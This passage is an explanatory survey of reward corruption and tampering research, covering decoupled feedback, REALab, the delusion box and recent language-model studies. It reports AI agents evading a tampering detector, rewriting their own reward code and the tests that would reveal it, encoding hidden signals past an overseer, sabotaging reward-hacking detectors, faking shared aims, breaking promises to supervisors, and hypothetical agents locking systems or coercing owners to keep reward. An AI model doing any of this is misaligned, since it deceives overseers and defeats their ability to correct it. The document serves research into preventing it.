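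Occasional access to an accurate verifier helps, but the agent may need it very often. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which training switched to an accurate verifier at regular intervals. For models that would otherwise have stopped improving too early, using it every ten training steps was enough to keep them learning, though more slowly. A model whose training would otherwise have collapsed needed it every second step, and even then kept producing the word that triggered the false reward.

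## Checking each reward from several states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can check a state's reward only from that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. This limit is why both Bayesian agents failed in the ten-room example. The robot in the shower has the same problem, since nothing it observes in the kitchen can contradict the faulty sensor.

### Decoupled feedback

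With decoupled feedback, an agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. Everitt and colleagues replace the single observed reward function with a collection of them, one for each state the agent can be in. They write R̂_s(s′) for the reward that an agent in state s observes for state s′. At each step, the environment picks a state s′ at random, and the agent receives the pair

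⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩

If an agent in s has no way to learn the reward of s′, the second entry is blank.

An observation graph has a dot for each state, and an arrow from s to s′ if an agent in s can learn the reward of s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each dot has one arrow, which loops back to the same dot. If a robot can learn the rewards of all ten rooms from any of them, the graph has 100 arrows, ten pointing to each room. The robot can then check a room's reward by comparing the ten readings of it, one taken from each room.

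Everitt and colleagues also adapt their assumption of limited corruption so that safe states never give a false reading about any state, and at most q of the other states do. The assumption ties errors to the state the agent is in, not the state it is learning about. In the shower, the wet sensor may give a false reward for any room, but in the kitchen it is dry and gives the correct reward for the shower.

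### An example with two rooms

Suppose a house has only a hall and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of the rooms is corrupt. Every reading it gets for the hall is 0, and every reading for the kitchen is 1.

| | Readings in the hall | Readings in the kitchen | Possible true rewards (hall, kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | Hall 0 | Kitchen 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
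| Decoupled feedback | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | Hall 0, kitchen 1 | (0, 1) |

With ordinary feedback, both rooms could be worth 0 if the kitchen reading is false, or both could be worth 1 if the hall reading is false. The robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be false. With decoupled feedback, it can rule out everything except (0, 1). For example, if the kitchen were worth 0, the robot would have received a false reading in both rooms, which is impossible because at most one room is corrupt.

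The readings happen to agree here. If the robot observed a reward of 0 for the kitchen while in the hall and 1 while in the kitchen, it would know that one of the two rooms was corrupt, but it would need a reading from a third room to tell which.

### When the agent can learn every true reward

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the true reward of every state, in a finite expected number of steps, if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

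- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- The agent can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

A reading from a safe state is always correct, so one is enough. Without one, the agent takes a majority vote. If at most two states can give false readings (q = 2), it needs readings from at least five states. At least three of the readings are then correct, and these agree because the state being checked has only one true reward. With four readings, the vote could be tied.

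In the ten-room example, rooms 1 and 10 are corrupt. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.1, but the robot observes the reverse. With decoupled feedback, the robot gets the correct values for both rooms when it is in any of rooms 2 to 9, so the correct values win by eight votes to two. The robot settles in room 1, and its average regret falls from 0.9 towards 0.

The proof uses an agent that walks at random until it has collected every possible reading. The expected number of steps is at most

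4D × |A|^(2D) × |S|³

Here |A| is the number of actions, |S| is the number of states, and D is the expected number of steps, by the best route, between the two states that are hardest to travel between. For the ten rooms, D is 1 and the bound is 400,000 steps. This is loose, since a random walk through those rooms would collect all 100 readings in about 520 steps on average. The bound also grows exponentially with D, so the theorem guarantees that the agent will finish learning but not that it will do so quickly.

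Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent could sometimes manage with fewer readings by identifying corrupt states one at a time and then ignoring them. If q is 2 and the agent has already identified one corrupt room, at most one other is corrupt, so three other rooms are enough for each remaining vote.

Decoupled feedback still requires some limit on corruption. If every reading about a state is false in the same way, a vote among the readings gives the wrong answer. The impossibility result for unrestricted corruption therefore applies here too.

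Under the same two conditions, the average regret of the CR agent, which maximizes expected true reward, shrinks to zero:

lim (1/t) Reg(M, π_CR, t) = 0 as t → ∞

To prove this, Everitt and colleagues compare the CR agent with a simple strategy that explores until it knows the true rewards and then runs UCRL2, a standard learning algorithm. The exploration adds a limited amount of regret, and the regret of UCRL2 grows roughly with the square root of time, so running it a hundred times longer gives about ten times the total regret, or a tenth as much per step. The CR agent gives every possible world some probability and minimizes expected regret under those beliefs. If its regret grew in proportion to time in any of those worlds, the simple strategy would eventually have lower expected regret, which is impossible.

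The theorem does not cover an agent that only tries to receive the highest readings, and such an agent would still have a reason to stand in the shower.

### Actions, stories and careful evaluations

Everitt and colleagues apply these conditions to three other ways for an agent to learn what people want.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the agent watches a supervisor who knows the true reward. If the supervisor turns left at a junction, the agent can infer that what lies to the left is worth at least as much as what lies to the right. The supervisor's choice therefore gives the agent evidence about places within a few steps of the junction, but little about the junction itself.

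An agent can also learn values from stories, as Riedl and Harrison proposed in 2016. News reports, novels and fairy tales convey values by how they describe actions and their outcomes. A robot in any room could read a story about a flooded bathroom. A fault might garble the stories in some states, and Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent finding a state where it receives only stories about its own greatness. Stories it read in other states could outweigh these.

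In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a person occasionally evaluates a situation carefully. The person can do this while the robot is in a safe state, such as in the laboratory.

| Source of feedback | Rewards the agent can learn about in a given state | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | That state only | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Supervisor's actions | States within a few steps | Often not |
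| Stories | Any state that a story can describe | Plausibly, through a majority vote |
| Careful evaluation | Any situation that the person evaluates | Yes, if the agent receives the evaluations in a safe state |

The more robust methods are also harder to build. Everitt and colleagues say that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is often much easier to build than a CIRL agent, which may be more feasible than an agent that learns from stories or careful evaluations. They expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest, and compare this to how people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

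The sources also differ in when they help. Everitt and Hutter noted in 2018 that a supervisor's actions give information about the future, so an agent can learn that a state is bad before it goes there. Comparisons of past events come too late to prevent the first visit. However, a reward model can withhold high reward from a situation that looks good until data from a trusted situation confirms that it is good. Everitt and Hutter doubted that decoupled data would always be enough by itself, because an agent that keeps feeding false data to its reward model may eventually change what the model rewards.

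### A misread supervisor

Researchers disagreed about whether faulty sensors could mislead a CIRL agent as they do an ordinary one. Some argued that the agent was safe because it treats its observations only as evidence about the true reward, so it has no incentive to corrupt them. Others replied that it is just as vulnerable because it observes only the supervisor's actions, not the true reward. Everitt and colleagues constructed an example in which the agent fails.

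In the example, a robot and its supervisor move together between a kitchen and a bathroom. The robot can choose the room itself or wait and let the supervisor press a button for one of the rooms. In the kitchen, the buttons don't affect where the two go. In the bathroom, the robot always sees the supervisor press the bathroom button, and afterwards they end up in each room half the time. The robot considers two explanations.

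| | The robot's camera is faulty in the bathroom | The camera works |
|---|---|---|
| Room the supervisor prefers | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button the supervisor presses | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button the robot sees the supervisor press | Bathroom | Bathroom |
| How often the button works | Half the time | Half the time |

Both explanations fit everything the robot can observe, however long it watches. Since cameras usually work, the robot concludes that the supervisor prefers the bathroom and stays there forever, which is the worst thing the robot could do if the camera is faulty.

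The robot fails because all its evidence about the supervisor's preference comes from the bathroom. If the buttons also worked in the kitchen, and the robot knew that its camera was reliable there, it could learn this preference by watching the supervisor choose. Everitt and colleagues needed a much more elaborate scenario to mislead this agent than to mislead an ordinary one, so they suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

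### Errors that all the sources share

The vote works only if most of the readings about a state are correct. This is plausible for a wet sensor or a broken camera, which affects the agent only in some places. It is much less plausible for errors in human judgement, because a person who overrates confident answers will do so wherever the agent asks. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

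Developers of language models often combine several models' judgements by a similar vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how independent such judges are. Nine language models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it. If the models had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, at 71.8%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them.

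Kohli measures independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Human annotators were more independent, with scores between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three datasets Kohli used. But because the human majority defines the correct answer, an error that most people share would not appear in these figures at all.

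Newer models have replaced most of Kohli's nine, but the problem is not limited to them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges, and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that one decision model had made with high confidence. The study could not determine why, but the possible causes it lists include similar training, overly literal reading, and a reluctance to give top marks.

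Averaging several reward models has the same weakness. It cancels errors that differ from model to model, but not a bias that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training against an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that suits the biased average. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) had already observed in practice that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the members were pretrained separately, but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors.

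A safe state makes voting unnecessary, but it protects only against the faults that the engineers have excluded from it. If the person who evaluates situations in the laboratory has the same bias as everyone else, the agent learns the biased reward with full confidence. Decoupled feedback would not have helped in the boat race either. The game's program gives the same points for the lagoon targets no matter from which state the agent checks them, so all the readings would agree. A person who watched the boat and knew that the aim was to win could have corrected the reward, because their judgement would not have depended on the game's scoring rule.

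### Checking a state against its neighbours

An agent without decoupled feedback can still check a state's reward indirectly with the method of Mancuso and colleagues, which assumes that true rewards change gradually. Suppose the designers specify that the rewards of adjacent rooms differ by at most 0.3, and the rooms on either side of the shower are worth 0.4 and 0.6. The shower's true reward must be between 0.1 and 0.7 to be within 0.3 of the first room's, and between 0.3 and 0.9 to be within 0.3 of the second's. It must satisfy both limits, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and a reading of 1 is false.

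Mancuso and colleagues propose two ways to measure how badly a state conflicts with others. The agent can count the states whose readings are incompatible with it, or add up the sizes of the conflicts. Their full algorithm compares all the states in the environment, which is impossible when the environment is large. In their experiments, they used a version that compares only the states the agent visits in a single run. The guarantee for this version requires corrupt states to stand out in every possible run, which is a much stronger assumption.

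The method could also reduce the time people spend giving decoupled feedback. Careful human evaluations take time, so an agent should ask about the states where an answer would help most, and it can use the range of possible rewards to choose them. If the shower's reward could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 and another suspicious room's reward is between 0.45 and 0.5, a question about the shower will usually be more useful. Mancuso and colleagues suggest choosing the question that most reduces the upper bound on the agent's regret, but they did not test this.

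### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted decoupled feedback to agents that can cause the corruption themselves, for example by interfering with the device that stores their ratings. At each step, their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses the rating to adjust only the probability of the rated action.

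The rating reflects the long-term consequences of an action, so the agent learns to choose the action with the highest rating at each step, without planning ahead. Suppose it can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. At first, it does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved rating | Average rating if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average rating with decoupled approval |
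|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Ordinarily, tampering raises its own rating, so training makes it more common. With decoupled approval, tampering raises the rating of whichever action the agent happened to ask about. The average ratings for work and tampering both rise by 5, so work still rates 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues proved that the expected change to the policy is then exactly the same as it would be without tampering.

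A supervisor could achieve the same effect by rating every action before the agent takes it, since an action cannot change a rating that the agent already has. But the agent would then have to wait for a rating at every step.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails if an action specifically raises its own rating. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The user would then rate persuasion highly when later asked about it, whichever action the assistant was taking at the time.

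### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in *REALab*, the simulated 3D world that stores feedback in physical objects. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks, which it can push, carry or throw. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones. The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that unlocks a door and collect a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode.

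| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

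The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Decoupled approval with policy gradient training matched that rate. Much of the improvement came from using approval without planning ahead. With Q-learning, that change reduced tampering from 78% to 26%, and decoupling reduced it further to 12%. Agents that used ordinary approval collected apples until they came close to the blocks, then moved the blocks when doing so immediately raised the rating.

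The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. The approval ratings came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from people, and the agents trained for about 100 million steps. People would also find it harder to rate an action the agent never carries out, because they would have to imagine its consequences.

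*REALab* is a lenient test in other ways too. Its designers call it a valid but incomplete unit test because a method that fails there is probably unsafe elsewhere, but one that passes may still fail in the real world. Agents could complete the tasks without ever noticing the blocks, so the designers sometimes had to place the blocks closer to the apples. The blocks also could not produce a lasting increase in the rating of one particular action, the kind of tampering most likely to defeat decoupled approval.

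### Later tests with language models and a blocked camera

*MONA* (2025) tested a related idea on language models. Its method trains an agent on each step separately and relies on an overseer to judge whether the step will lead to good results. In one task, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision. The model learned to hide the nationality in its wording when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not when trained with *MONA*'s method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one.

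The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of letting a frozen model finish the task, an approach they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The hidden signals returned. The model in training encoded the nationality in the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions followed that tone. The frozen model was a separate system, but it was not an independent check because it based its decisions on text that the model in training had written.

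*MONA* also includes a small grid world in which the agent can block a camera. The agent has to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects this. An agent that pushes another box in front of the camera can put two boxes in the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that ordinary reinforcement learning led to this behaviour in 91.5% of cases. The rate was 0% with approval from an overseer that had perfect foresight, and the agent then did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

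Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned model of approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor performance to insufficient training. The runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

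## Wireheading and tampering with the reward process

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and noticed that the animals kept returning to the place where they received electrical stimulation. The rats also learned to press a lever to get it. In later experiments, rats pressed such levers several thousand times an hour for days, crossed electrified grids to reach them, and starved when they had to choose between stimulation and food. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept going until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes in the telencephalon slowed down sharply after four to eight hours. Everitt and Hutter, who trace the term to this work, mention similar effects in people with implanted electrodes.

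The researchers implanted the electrode and supplied the lever, so the rats only had to discover what the lever did. The experiments therefore show how completely a direct route to reward can take over behaviour once it exists, but they do not show that an animal or a program would set out to build one.

### Four points of interference

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter drew diagrams of everything that affects an agent's reward and asked, for each part, whether the agent's own actions could change it. They illustrated the possibilities with hypothetical cases:

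- Reward signal: A program that manages a computer system notices that one variable in memory always matches its reward. It overwrites the variable with a huge number, then encrypts the system so that nobody can change it back.
- Reward function: An agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write its own update, which replaces the reward function with one that always returns the maximum.
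- Observations: A surveillance agent earns more reward when it sees less crime, so it short-circuits its cameras.
- Human feedback: A program that runs a city learns what residents want from a web form. It finds that it can fill in the form itself, and soon it is approving all its own actions, including the action of approving them.

A change to the reward function can last, while a change to the reward signal affects only the reward at that moment, so the agent has to keep repeating it. False feedback works more slowly because it has to retrain the reward function first, but its effect may also last.

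Even when the equipment is secure, a robot can corrupt its reward by influencing the person who gives it. In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, someone rewards a household robot with a remote control that responds only to that person's fingerprint and sends its signal through an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever it gets less than the maximum reward. The channel still works correctly, but the reward no longer measures how well the robot does the housework. The influence can also be milder, as when a robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question to which the natural answer is "paper clips".

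Everitt and Hutter proved that for an agent that maximizes its reward signal, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, no matter how the agent obtained the reward. Such an agent would do the task as intended only where tampering brought no more reward. Few real tasks offer the maximum reward at every step, so tampering could often bring more.

### The delusion box

An agent could go further and control everything it observes. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent chooses an action and writes a small program for the box. The program takes the true observation and returns the one the agent receives. At first, the box passes observations through unchanged.

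Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents that differ in what they maximize. All four have unlimited computing power and have explored enough to suspect that the box exists.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward, which is part of its observations | Sets the reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal soon, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
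| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement learning agent, they worked out how confident it needs to be. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and r̄ the reward per step, between 0 and 1, that it expects from ordinary behaviour if the box exists. Trying to use the box earns at least P on average, because it brings a reward of 1 if the box is real. Not trying earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

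P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be more than two-thirds sure, and at 0.9 it needs to be about 91% sure. An agent with a higher reward from honest work needs more evidence, but enough evidence will convince any agent that expects less than the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence that the box exists before using it if its goal is far away, because each extra step halves the value of reaching the goal. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking it convincingly takes two, the agent will use the box as soon as it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1/256. Rewarding an agent for reaching a goal instead of for a running score therefore doesn't prevent tampering when the agent judges success from observations it can falsify.

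The knowledge-seeking agent, by contrast, gains nothing from a program it wrote itself. The box's output gives it no information about the outside world, and using the box hides observations that could. Ring and Orseau argued this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly. Such an agent would be little use for cleaning an office, since its goal doesn't depend on whether the office is clean.

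Ring and Orseau also let the environment change the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box can give itself full reward forever, unless something alters its code. In a simplified case, they showed that the reinforcement learning agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. A wireheading agent might therefore actively protect its program, as the program in Everitt and Hutter's example does when it encrypts the system after raising its own reward.

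### Reward function tampering and input tampering

Everitt and colleagues reduced these possibilities to two in their work on reward tampering, first published in 2019. An agent tampers with its reward function if it violates the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward function to match, or come to match, the intended one. These conditions usually include leaving the function's code alone and not interfering with the feedback that trains it. The definition also covers tampering with the function's output, and it counts false feedback as tampering with the function because the feedback determines what the function becomes.

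Input tampering concerns the information that the reward function receives. The designers assume that what the reward function observes is related to the facts that matter, and they allow this relationship to vary within limits. The agent tampers with its input if it pushes the relationship outside those limits. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, but this is not tampering because the designers expect it. Input tampering includes cutting the power to a camera, building a delusion box, and using the bucket that makes tomatoes look watered in the tomato-watering gridworld.

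Everitt and colleagues illustrate reward function tampering with a board on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks. Two settings, each +1 or −1, determine the observed reward:

R̂ = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The settings mistakenly start at θ_d = −1 and θ_r = +1, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also switch the settings itself by reaching the squares that control them. Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can bring in any combination of them.

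| What the agent does | θ_d | θ_r | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user, brings the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, brings the rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both to +1, brings everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

If an ordinary reinforcement learning agent knows the board, it will choose the last row. The second row also counts as tampering, although the agent never touches the settings, because the agent avoids a correction that the designers were relying on the user to make.

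In a second version of the board, the agent sees only four squares, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if by taping small pictures to its camera lens. The reward function still counts the diamonds in that view correctly, but the count includes the fake ones.

Tampering is an instrumental goal in these examples. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. Neither condition requires the agent to understand what it is doing. The *REALab* agents that moved the blocks storing their feedback learned to do so by trial and error. An agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it also needs them to navigate. If the reward function has its own camera,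 blinding that camera doesn't affect the agent's own observations. Some designs remove the instrumental goal, for instance by having the agent judge future outcomes with its present reward function.

Whether something counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended, and the distinction is not always clear. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter listed the self-driving car with the faulty GPS receiver as a case of badly specified observations. Everitt and colleagues later used almost the same example for input tampering. The receiver was already faulty when the car discovered this, so the earlier description seems to fit better.

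### Cheating that spreads

Everitt and colleagues thought that most agents at the time were incapable of serious tampering. The closest real case they gave was Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to get more "likes". Language models that can read and edit files have since made direct experiments on tampering possible.

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues, tested whether a model that learns easy forms of gaming will go on to harder ones without further training. The researchers trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to game the reward, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the models a new task that let them edit the code that calculated their reward. A model trained on the whole series rewrote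 its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). In seven of those, it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

Retraining a model not to cheat in the early situations made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it, and adding training against harmful behaviour did not prevent it. Tampering was rare, the researchers had built every situation to make cheating easy, and the models are now several generations old. Still, the experiment showed that tampering can emerge from training on milder misbehaviour, even if the model was never rewarded for tampering itself.

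In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, reasoned about harmful goals, and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

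Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (inoculation prompting) stopped cheating from leading to other misbehaviour. Because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and selected the vulnerable tasks, the results show how cheating can lead to other misbehaviour, but not how often it does so in normal development.

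### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model can cheat out of habit, without regard to reward. For example, it may have learned to skip difficult tests wherever it finds them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI studied a more general tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its output, and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker does not necessarily cheat. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves in the same way as a model that shares the developers' aims.

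The written reasoning of some models reveals that they are seeking reward. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training, answered 4 after its reasoning mentioned the conflict. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity and warn that written reasoning is an unreliable measure. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of the model mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, but their final actions targeted the grader in 39 to 42%.

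A model may disbelieve a prompt that states the grader's preference, or recognise that it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. The documents described what the grader and another authority preferred, but never how an AI behaved. The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's side.

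The preferences had to conflict. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. So Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers style f and the developer prefers the alternative, and the other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f)

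A large positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the models would have no other reason to choose one. The alternatives to the grader were the developer (represented by OpenAI's leadership), users and an invented European law.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

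They then applied it to four versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model's preference for the grader over each rival grew during training. When the documents set two of the rivals against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little, though they should have widened too if later versions were just absorbing documents better. The preference for the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

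In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
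|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version of the model broke its promise about as often before it saw any documents as after it learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior more, and it then kept its promise. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on what it expected to earn reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

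Training that rewards cheating also increases reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open-weight models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. The average gap in favour of the grader on one coding style rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the retrained one for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something more general than editing tests. Documents about OpenAI's leadership may have had little effect on Kimi K2.5, a model from another company, but this would apply to both its original and retrained versions.

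These experiments measure whether beliefs about the grader change a model's behaviour, not how much it reasons about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Schoen and Nitishinskaya as finding that such reasoning also increased during o3's training. The results on growth come from a single training run of an older model, and most of the tasks were short. The method also needed many adjustments to work reliably, so a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model might be due to the documents rather than the model.

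According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests the model was using the representation to earn reward.

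### Does reward become the goal?

Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box because it maximizes reward by definition. Researchers dispute whether training produces agents of that kind. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that it usually does not. On this account, reward strengthens the computations that led to it during training, but does not automatically become the agent's goal.

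In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot is using as it works, which concern trash and bins. Later, the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. It could press the button itself, but nothing in its training has strengthened the pursuit of button presses. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change it into a robot that no longer collects trash. Turner thinks that people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

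One objection is that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main goal. Selection also can't distinguish reward from anything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for pursuing reward.

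Turner accepts that an agent would learn to press the button if it stumbled on it early, and suggests keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effects of pressing it. The *REALab* agents fit this account, because they learned by chance to move the blocks and had no other values to protect. The rats fit it too, because they pressed the lever just before each stimulation.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways:

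- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that the camera sees.

The two numbers have always matched, so the data support both explanations equally. The agent can find out which is right by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward rises to 1, the agent learns that controlling the camera's view is enough, and its best plan is to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it. The designers can't rule out the second explanation by giving more rewards, because every reward they give also passes through the camera.

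This argument assumes that the agent can think of both explanations, has no strong built-in preference for the intended one, loses little by running the experiment, and has enough options for tampering to be possible. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent chooses its actions by predicting how much reward they will bring, which Turner disputes. Turner agrees that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans for maximum reward, would wirehead, but does not think that real training leads to anything like AIXI. Turner's essay also covers only a family of training methods in which the agent doesn't plan with an explicit model of the world. The two arguments therefore conflict only over what kind of agent training will produce, which is an empirical question.

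MacDiarmid and colleagues' results support Turner's description of how reward works. Sabotage and false professions of loyalty earned the model nothing in training, so an agent that only pursued reward would have had no reason to engage in them. Rewarding the model for cheating appears to have changed its character more broadly. The effect of inoculation prompting also supports Turner's description, because it changed what the model learned from cheating even though the cheating still earned reward.

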